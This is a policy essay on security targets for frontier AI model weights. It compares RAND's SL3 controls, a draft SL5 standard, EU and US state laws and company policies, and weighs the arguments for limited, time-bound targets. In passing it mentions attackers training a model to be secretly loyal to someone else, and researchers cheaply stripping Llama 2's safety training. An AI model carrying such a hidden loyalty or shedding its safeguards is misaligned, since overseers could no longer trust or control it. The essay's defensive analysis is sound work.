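RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, turns the 2024 benchmark for that level into a list of 262 controls. RAND adapted them from a NIST catalogue that many security teams already use. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and they address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible.

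RAND designed the controls so that a laboratory could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. This is the time for building the defences, not how long they should hold. A laboratory that started on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is meant to stop far stronger attackers, but it has only 43 controls because it is a first instalment. It begins with facilities, hardware and staff because these take longer to prepare, and the task force allows a laboratory only six months to adopt SL5.

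A laboratory can rewrite its login rules in weeks, but buildings and chips take years to design. Finding and vetting people who are skilled enough to run the system and willing to accept the restrictions also takes time. If a building takes three years, a laboratory that wants the option of SL5 in 2029 has to start designing the building in 2026, perhaps before it knows whether it will need SL5. It can wait to start on SL3 until the need is much clearer, as long as the need is at least a year away.

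### The European code and the American state laws

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Each company that signs the code must define a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders not backed by states, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to be able to do later.

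The code therefore requires one part of a security target that many company policies leave vague. It doesn't require a company to include states among the attackers it expects, though leaving them out would be hard to justify for the developer of a leading model. It also doesn't require the company to state a probability, but the company must reduce the risks from theft to a level it can show is acceptable. The required measures include a register of every device and place where the weights are stored.

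The code comes closer than the company policies to setting how long weights must be kept secret. A company has to protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It is also exempt if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption covers one of the two ways a required secrecy period can end, when a thief could get the same ability elsewhere. Open-weight models are an average of four months behind the frontier, so the obligation for a typical frontier model might last only a few months after release.

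The exemption is harder to apply to models with uneven abilities. A model might score below an open-weight rival on most tests but be much better at finding flaws in browsers. If a regulator looked only at overall ability, the company could stop protecting weights that were still dangerous. Comparing the models on each dangerous ability separately would be safer.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. Its main effect is to make companies legally answerable for their own promises, which may also encourage them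 to promise less.

The California law also covers incidents, but it counts theft of the weights as a "critical safety incident" only if someone is killed or injured as a result. A spy might therefore run a stolen model for years without the company having to report the theft. The European code is stricter and requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

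New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. A short deadline helps other laboratories look for the same intruder, but the 72 hours start only when the company discovers the incident.

### Which parts of the target are missing

The table compares these aims as security targets. The dates matter most for the companies, whose policies change more often than laws do.

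| Aim | Asset | Attacker | Probability | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Model weights | Non-state attackers, untargeted state programmes, and employees without access to the weights | "Highly protected" against "most" attempts | None | 5–10% of staff, as an estimate |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry on automated research (July 2026) | Model weights | The strongest plausible attackers outside a safety regime; insiders up to the chief executive | A "strong argument" that theft won't make catastrophe significantly likelier | None | None |
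| OpenAI (April 2025) | Models with High or Critical capabilities | Left to its own analysis | Risk "sufficiently" reduced | None | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Model weights | RAND's classes, for SL2 to SL4 | RAND's wording | None | None |
| Meta (February 2025) | Its most dangerous models | Not named | As far as feasible | None | What is "commercially practicable" |
| xAI (August 2025) | Critical information about models | A motivated non-state actor | Theft prevented | None | None |
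| RAND's SL3 controls (August 2026) | Model weights | Organised criminals and insiders | "Can likely thwart" | None | Six to 12 months' work |
| Draft SL5 standard (March 2026) | Weights, research, and models' inputs and outputs | Top-priority state operations | None | None | Adoption within six months of a decision |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Weights and physical infrastructure | Chosen by the company, but including insiders and non-state outsiders | Risk "acceptable" | Until the weights are published or deleted, or an open model is better | None |
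| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Unreleased weights | Anyone inside or outside the company | None | While the weights are unreleased | None |

The period of secrecy is the part most often missing from these aims, and it would be one of the easiest to add. A laboratory already knows roughly when it will replace each model, and it can use published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind. A probability is harder to add, because the laboratory would have to estimate how many attacks it faces and how many would succeed.

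The aims are also hard to compare because they leave details unstated. Anthropic's covers some state programmes and xAI's covers none, but xAI aims to prevent theft, while Anthropic aims only to stop "most" attempts. Neither company has published a figure that would show whose weights are safer.

### Where the laboratories stand

The most recent public estimate of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security is in a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which put both companies at or just below SL3. The estimate is unverified and came from two unnamed sources. It is unclear whether they were counting the measures in place or judging which attackers the companies could stop. RAND had published its 262 detailed SL3 controls only fourteen weeks earlier, which left little time for a thorough assessment against all of them.

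The estimate is plausible and fits Anthropic's statement in August that no frontier developer can stop sophisticated insiders or the strongest states. A company that can't reliably stop insiders with real access would fall just short of SL3 even if it could keep out every criminal gang. But the difference between "at" and "just below" is important, because a company below SL3 has reached only SL2, which is meant to stop little more than lone professionals.

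Better evidence would include records of actual attacks. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to AI companies asking for data on attempted thefts of their models. The number of attempts is one of the main unknowns in any estimate of the hazard rate, and California's law doesn't require companies to disclose it.

Even full answers would need careful reading. Suppose a company reported 100 known attempts in a year, all of which failed. If each attempt had a 3 per cent chance of success, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all 100 would fail, so the data couldn't confidently rule out a success rate that high. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success. The attempts a company notices are also likely to be the clumsier ones, and 100 failures by amateurs would be very weak evidence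 of how well the company could resist a state.

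## Whether a relative and temporary target is defensible

A laboratory that aims to stop only some attackers, for only some time, accepts that someone may eventually get its weights. The case for choosing such a target anyway runs as follows:

1. No laboratory can keep its weights secret from every attacker forever.
2. Protection that a laboratory can afford prevents many thefts and delays others.
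3. Delay is valuable, because weights need to stay secret only for a limited time.
4. Demanding protection that nobody can provide wastes effort or encourages evasion.
5. Therefore a laboratory should aim to keep its weights from a named attacker for a named period.

### Testing the premises

Hardly anyone disputes that absolute secrecy is out of reach. Even Greenblatt's criterion is relative and temporary, since it allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance that one named state steals the weights within two years. The impossibility of absolute secrecy therefore can't justify protecting the weights only against criminals. Most of the disagreement is about which attacker the target should name and how long the weights should stay secret.

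Affordable protection also prevents thefts, because even the strongest states have to choose their targets. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, explains why in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). He thinks these states can break into almost anything. But each time they use an unknown software flaw, someone may notice and fix it, and finding another can cost millions of dollars. A laboratory that forces a thief to risk three such flaws instead of one is a less attractive target.

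A thief may steal from a less protected company instead, though. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky imagined ten companies with similarly capable models. He said that perfect protection at one or three of them would hardly make the world safer, because a state would steal from one of the others.

Suppose each of the ten companies has an independent 50 per cent chance of losing its weights over two years. The chance that thieves get at least one model is then 99.9 per cent, and perfect protection at three companies lowers it only to 99.2 per cent. If all ten cut their own risk to 10 per cent, the chance is still 65 per cent. To bring it below 10 per cent, each company would have to cut its risk to about 1 per cent. Affordable protection therefore does much more to protect a company's own secrets than to keep everyone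 safe, unless that company's model is well ahead of the rest.

How much a delay is worth depends on the model. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner worried most about a rival stealing a model that could automate AI research just as its developer was about to use it. If such models tripled the speed of research, keeping one secret for four more months would give the developer a year's worth of progress at the old speed. But a theft would also do more lasting damage than the theft of an ordinary model, which goes out of date, because the thief could use the stolen model to build its successors.

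The evidence that impossible demands backfire comes mostly from Karnofsky's account of Anthropic. He says the old policy's goals for ASL-4 were so daunting that staff could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline wouldn't arrive. Everyone also knew that the company might have to pause if it declared that a model had crossed the next threshold. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed it, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an outside assessment, Williams and Freund of the policy institute GovAI largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the change.

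But people may work hard towards a goal even if they never reach it. Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in 2022. Ladish reported that it had a few dozen by February 2024 and planned to double. The company was growing quickly and would have hired some of them anyway, but Karnofsky credits the old policy with part of the growth. He concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

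That is good advice for a company deciding what to promise on its own, but it is not a reason for governments and companies to stop developing protection that nobody can provide today.

The argument also tacitly assumes that having the model with imperfect protection is better than not having it, which may be false for some models.

### Karnofsky on cost and priorities

Karnofsky wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can per unit of "business pain". He fears that if a rule costs a great deal and achieves little, staff will follow its letter rather than its purpose, and people will turn against safety rules in general. (His wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders, so he has a large financial stake in the company.)

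He thinks Anthropic's old policy directed a lot of effort to a few measures against weight theft, especially limits on outgoing data. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack. The two incidents in Anthropic's August risk report support his concern, because limits on outgoing data would not have prevented either one.

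He told 80,000 Hours that he was also thinking about shifting the emphasis from confidentiality (keeping attackers from getting the model) to integrity (keeping them from tampering with it). An attacker might, for example, train a model to be secretly loyal to someone else. If attackers had sabotaged seven of ten companies, everyone would be very glad to have the other three, so each company's work on integrity is useful even if the others do nothing.

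Whether ordinary security work should come first depends on how harmful a theft would be. Suppose a laboratory can afford either an isolated network or a general clean-up of software and access rights. The network would cut the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 15 per cent. The clean-up would cut it only to 18 per cent, but would also cut the chance of tampering from 10 to 5 per cent. If theft and tampering are equally harmful, the clean-up is better, because it removes seven percentage points of risk instead of five. If theft is three times as harmful as tampering, each point of theft risk counts three times, so the network is better, with a weighted reduction of 15 points against 11 for the clean-up.

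Judging each measure by what it adds can undervalue measures that achieve little until the whole set is in place. Isolating a network, for example, does little if one connection is forgotten. Likewise, if each of Karnofsky's ten companies considers only what its own spending would achieve, all ten may reject a programme that would be well worth the money if they all adopted it.

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, whereas Anthropic expected ASL-3 to need 5 to 10 per cent of its staff. A company that spent a third of its budget on security while its competitors did not would soon fall behind them.

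To share the cost, Brundage suggests that governments fund security research and companies publish their results, so that each laboratory doesn't have to solve everything itself. He also wants laboratories to be able to adjust "security vs. convenience" for each model, so that only the few most sensitive ones need the most expensive protection. Both ideas would make an ambitious target more affordable, though the second works only if a laboratory recognises a dangerous model before someone steals it.

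### When one theft is too many

Setting a limited target means accepting some chance of theft. If a single stolen copy could help someone kill millions of people, critics can reasonably say that a laboratory unable to guard the model shouldn't build it. Ladish adds that a group willing to steal a model would probably be less careful with it than the developer. His research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

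A limited target can lead to the same conclusion if the laboratory bases it on the harm. Let p be the chance of theft during the required secrecy period, H the harm a theft would cause and B the benefit of having the model. Building it is worthwhile only if

B > pH,

which means that p must be less than B/H. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, the laboratory can accept at most a 5 per cent chance of theft. For a model that must stay secret for three years, Greenblatt's standards allow a 15 to 28 per cent chance, so even a laboratory that met them shouldn't build it. It would have to get the yearly chance of theft down to 1.7 per cent first.

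H should include only the harm that the theft adds. If another company is about to publish an equally dangerous model, holding back prevents very little. Karnofsky thinks some of Anthropic's rivals would welcome a pause by Anthropic because it would give them a better chance to win. But every laboratory can say that its rivals would go ahead anyway, so the argument is a convenient excuse. It is least convincing when the laboratory is well ahead, because without that laboratory's work such a model might not exist for some time.

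The formula doesn't help if the possible harm has no limit, as some people would say of human extinction. Any chance of theft is then too high, so SL5 fails the test along with every lesser standard. That is an argument against building the model at all, but it gives no reason to prefer a strict security target to a modest one.

### When the company can move the target

A company that decides which attackers it must stop, with what probability and for how long, can also choose an easier target later. Habryka argues that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He compares Anthropic to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. He says Anthropic's staff had explicitly told him to hold the company to its thresholds.

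Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with demanding requirements that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, but now begins with lower requirements and raises them if others do more or if it has a clear lead. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

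The problem with this objection is that Anthropic abandoned the strict target. It would have had to revise or break any promise it couldn't keep, and its policy already included an escape clause. Williams and Freund, who had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, conclude that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

Anthropic's retreat shows that strict wording doesn't prevent a company from backing down, but it could weaken a modest target just as easily. Stating the target in numbers would at least make the change visible. Outsiders can't tell if a company starts to interpret "highly protected" more loosely, but they would notice if it changed 90 per cent to 80. A company could also base the period of secrecy on something it doesn't control, such as an independent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind.

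Advance notice of policy changes would help too. Habryka complained that Anthropic didn't promise any. Williams and Freund suggest that a company could also commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, and require its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. These measures wouldn't stop a company determined to retreat, but they would make it harder to do so unnoticed.

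### When a lead can be stolen

Habryka doubts that racing China makes sense if China can steal the winner's model. How much of the lead survives depends on the hazard rate h. If a lead would last for a time T without theft, its average length with theft is

(1 − exp(−hT))/h.

The table assumes that the lead ends as soon as someone steals the weights.

| Average wait for a theft | What remains of a 12-month lead | What remains of a 4-month lead |
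|---|---|---|
| 9 years (Greenblatt's 80% standard) | 11.4 months | 3.9 months |
| 2 years | 9.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 6 months | 5.2 months | 2.9 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |

Habryka is right if a state would get the weights within weeks. If it would take two years on average, the leader would keep nearly four-fifths of a 12-month lead, and usually more, since the thief also needs enough chips to use the model. Habryka worries that people will plan as if the top row of the table applies when the bottom row does.

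An honest limited target would help to correct that mistake. If a laboratory said that it could stop criminals but that a determined state would probably get its weights within a year, nobody could reasonably assume that its lead was safe. But "secure against criminal groups" can easily be shortened to "secure" in a minister's briefing, so the laboratory should publish its target together with its estimate of how long it could keep the weights from a state.

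### Aschenbrenner's demand for state-proof security

Aschenbrenner also worried about stolen leads, but in *Situational Awareness* (2024) he argued that American laboratories had to protect their weights and key research secrets from states, and that basically nothing else they did would matter if they failed.

He wanted a lead mainly to allow time for safety. A leader one to two years ahead could spend an extra six months making sure that a superintelligent system was safe, but a lead of one to two months would not allow that. Theft could turn a long lead into a short one. He also expected Russia, Iran and North Korea to steal whatever China could.

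Aschenbrenner didn't think companies could do this alone. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights despite an all-out private effort, if that was its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could get the chance of theft below 10%. Aschenbrenner gives no time period for the estimate, so we can't properly compare it with Greenblatt's criterion.

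He answers the problem of slower development by arguing that companies and countries face different incentives. A 10 per cent slowdown might hurt one company against its rivals, but the country would be better off keeping a lead at 90 per cent of full speed than losing all of it to thieves. Over a year, a 10 per cent slowdown would set a company back about five weeks. The three leading American companies released roughly equal models within three weeks of one another in February 2026, so any of them would have noticed that delay.

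Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but the best estimates since then put open-weight models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Perfect protection of today's weights would therefore preserve a lead of months. He could reply that leads are short because laboratories have leaked their methods, and the evidence doesn't rule this out. But in that case, a laboratory would also have to protect its algorithmic insights, which are much harder to keep secret.

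He also made a concession that brings him closer to the lesser target. He thought that China probably hadn't yet grasped the importance of advanced AI, so laboratories "only" had to keep their security ahead of the intensity of its spying. They could start by defending against ordinary economic espionage, then quickly strengthen their security with the government's help. He even thought the theft of GPT-4's weights wouldn't matter much. This is a relative target, measured against an attacker that gets stronger over time.

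Aschenbrenner and Karnofsky therefore disagree about how fast the target should rise and what to do if a dangerous model arrives before security is ready for it. Aschenbrenner thought the United States would then have to choose between pressing ahead, with the model exposed, and waiting for better security, at the risk of losing its lead. Karnofsky doesn't want Anthropic to commit unilaterally to waiting. Aschenbrenner's argument about timing is stronger, because hardware and data centres take years to redesign. If a laboratory's target covers only current attackers, it may be unable to stop more capable ones later.

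### What better security does to a race

Better security could make states race harder, because the winner would keep the prize. Let W be the value to a state of being the only one with the most powerful model, L the value if only its rival has it, and S the value to each if both do. If the loser steals the model with probability p, winning is worth (1 − p)W + pS and losing is worth (1 − p)L + pS. The advantage of winning is the difference,

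(1 − p)(W − L).

If better security cuts the chance of theft from 80 to 20 per cent, winning becomes four times as important. Both states then have more reason to hurry and take risks with safety.

Security can also slow a race down once one side is ahead. A leader that expects to keep its model secret can use some of its lead for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but one that expects a theft next month has no lead to use. Nobody has measured either effect, and which is larger probably depends on how close the race is. The bigger prize matters more when the rivals are level, though the extra time for safety work may matter more when one is a year ahead.

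States' incentive to race depends on how secure they believe model weights are, and that belief may be quite wrong. If Habryka is right that people have overestimated this security, states are already racing for an advantage they couldn't keep. In that case, a laboratory that published a realistic estimate of the risk of theft would weaken the incentive without changing its defences.

### Deterrence by sabotage

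Some strategists see benefits in laboratories that rival states can sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state aggressively tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, so states that expect this have less reason to try.

The proposal works only if rivals can see a project and disrupt it, so it relies on espionage, sabotage, transparency and an understanding that states won't fortify their projects against one another. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against a superpower implausible in any case, and name terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders as the attackers to stop, which corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3. They favour this limited target partly for strategic reasons, so a government that adopted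 their plan might not want its laboratories to reach SL5. A rival that saw a laboratory being fortified to that level might also attack before the work was finished.

Guarding the weights needn't prevent this kind of deterrence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that the expected attacks include physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Encryption and slow cables could keep a thief from copying a laboratory's model while leaving its buildings as vulnerable to missiles as before. But a spy with enough access to report on a project's progress may also have enough to help steal the model, so a state that tolerates such spying accepts some risk of theft. Agreed inspections would be a safer way to monitor progress if states could negotiate them.

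Karnofsky doubts that vulnerability to sabotage would restrain anyone. He told 80,000 Hours that states might suspect sabotage and go ahead anyway, because each would fear that the other was about to go ahead. He also thinks that if powerful AI arrives soon, everyone will probably be fairly vulnerable, and that reducing this vulnerability could be good. Emphasizing integrity, as he was considering, would weaken the threat of sabotage as a deterrent more directly than keeping the weights secret would, because integrity measures are meant to prevent sabotage.

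### Two laboratories with the same chance of theft

Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models and the same 10 per cent yearly chance of having their weights stolen. Alder says it takes security very seriously. Birch says it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its weights from criminals and lone insiders for 18 months, and that the total chance of theft over that time, including theft by states, is about 15 per cent. Birch has also rehearsed its response to a theft and published a list of models it won't build.

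Alder's and Birch's weights are equally safe today, but the two laboratories differ in how they decide whether to train a model that could help design a biological weapon and whose weights would need to stay secret for three years. At their current level of security, the chance of theft in that time is 27 per cent. Birch has said that it won't build such a model unless the chance is below 5 per cent, so it waits. Alder has set no limit, and will probably decide under pressure from customers and investors.

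Birch also does better after a break-in. It can't get the stolen copy back, but it knows whom to warn, which accounts to close and which keys to destroy. If it removes the intruder within four months, and each laboratory releases a new model every four months, the thief gets at most two models. At Alder, an intruder might stay for a year and take three or four. Governments and software makers can plan around Birch's 15 per cent figure, but Alder has given them no such figure.

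Birch could still abuse its target. If a state stole the weights, Birch could truthfully say that it had met its goal of stopping criminals, so it also has to publish the total chance of theft. If Birch invented its figures, it would be worse than Alder, because people would rely on those figures.

A limited target is defensible if the laboratory meets these conditions:

| Condition | Who could check it |
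|---|---|
| The target gives an attacker, a probability and a period, plus the total chance of theft from everyone | Anyone, once the laboratory publishes it |
| The period is as long as this model's weights need to stay secret | Groups that compare models, such as AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI |
| Realistic tests support the probability | Hired attackers or an intelligence agency, reporting to someone outside the company |
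| The laboratory has rehearsed what it will do after a theft | A regulator or auditor, through an unannounced exercise |
| It has said which models it won't build or keep | Its board and a regulator, before training starts |
| It announces and explains any weakening before it takes effect | Anyone |

Testers can disprove a claimed probability much more easily than they can confirm it. Nevo proposes four realistic attacks a year, or eight in two years. If all eight failed, we could be 95 per cent confident only that such attacks succeed less than 31 per cent of the time. The laboratory would need 59 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the success rate is below 5 per cent. Testers would therefore also have to study how the defences work and attack each layer separately.

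The company shouldn't be its own judge. Brundage points out that if the public never learns of a break-in, the company may face no direct consequences. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances.

Reviewers are hard to find, however. Karnofsky says that government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices, and that non-profit reviewers might be hoping for donations from Anthropic's employees. Williams and Freund reply that a firm promise to work with independent reviewers would encourage more of them to set up.

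The promise not to build certain models may be the hardest to get. Karnofsky has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks a laboratory should pause alone, and said in February 2026 that he might adapt it for publication. He doesn't want to turn it into a commitment, because he has very little confidence that he can define those circumstances well in advance. But a laboratory could start with one clear case by promising that, if a model's weights would have to stay secret for three years, it wouldn't train the model until outside testers had found good evidence that the yearly chance of theft was below 2 per cent.
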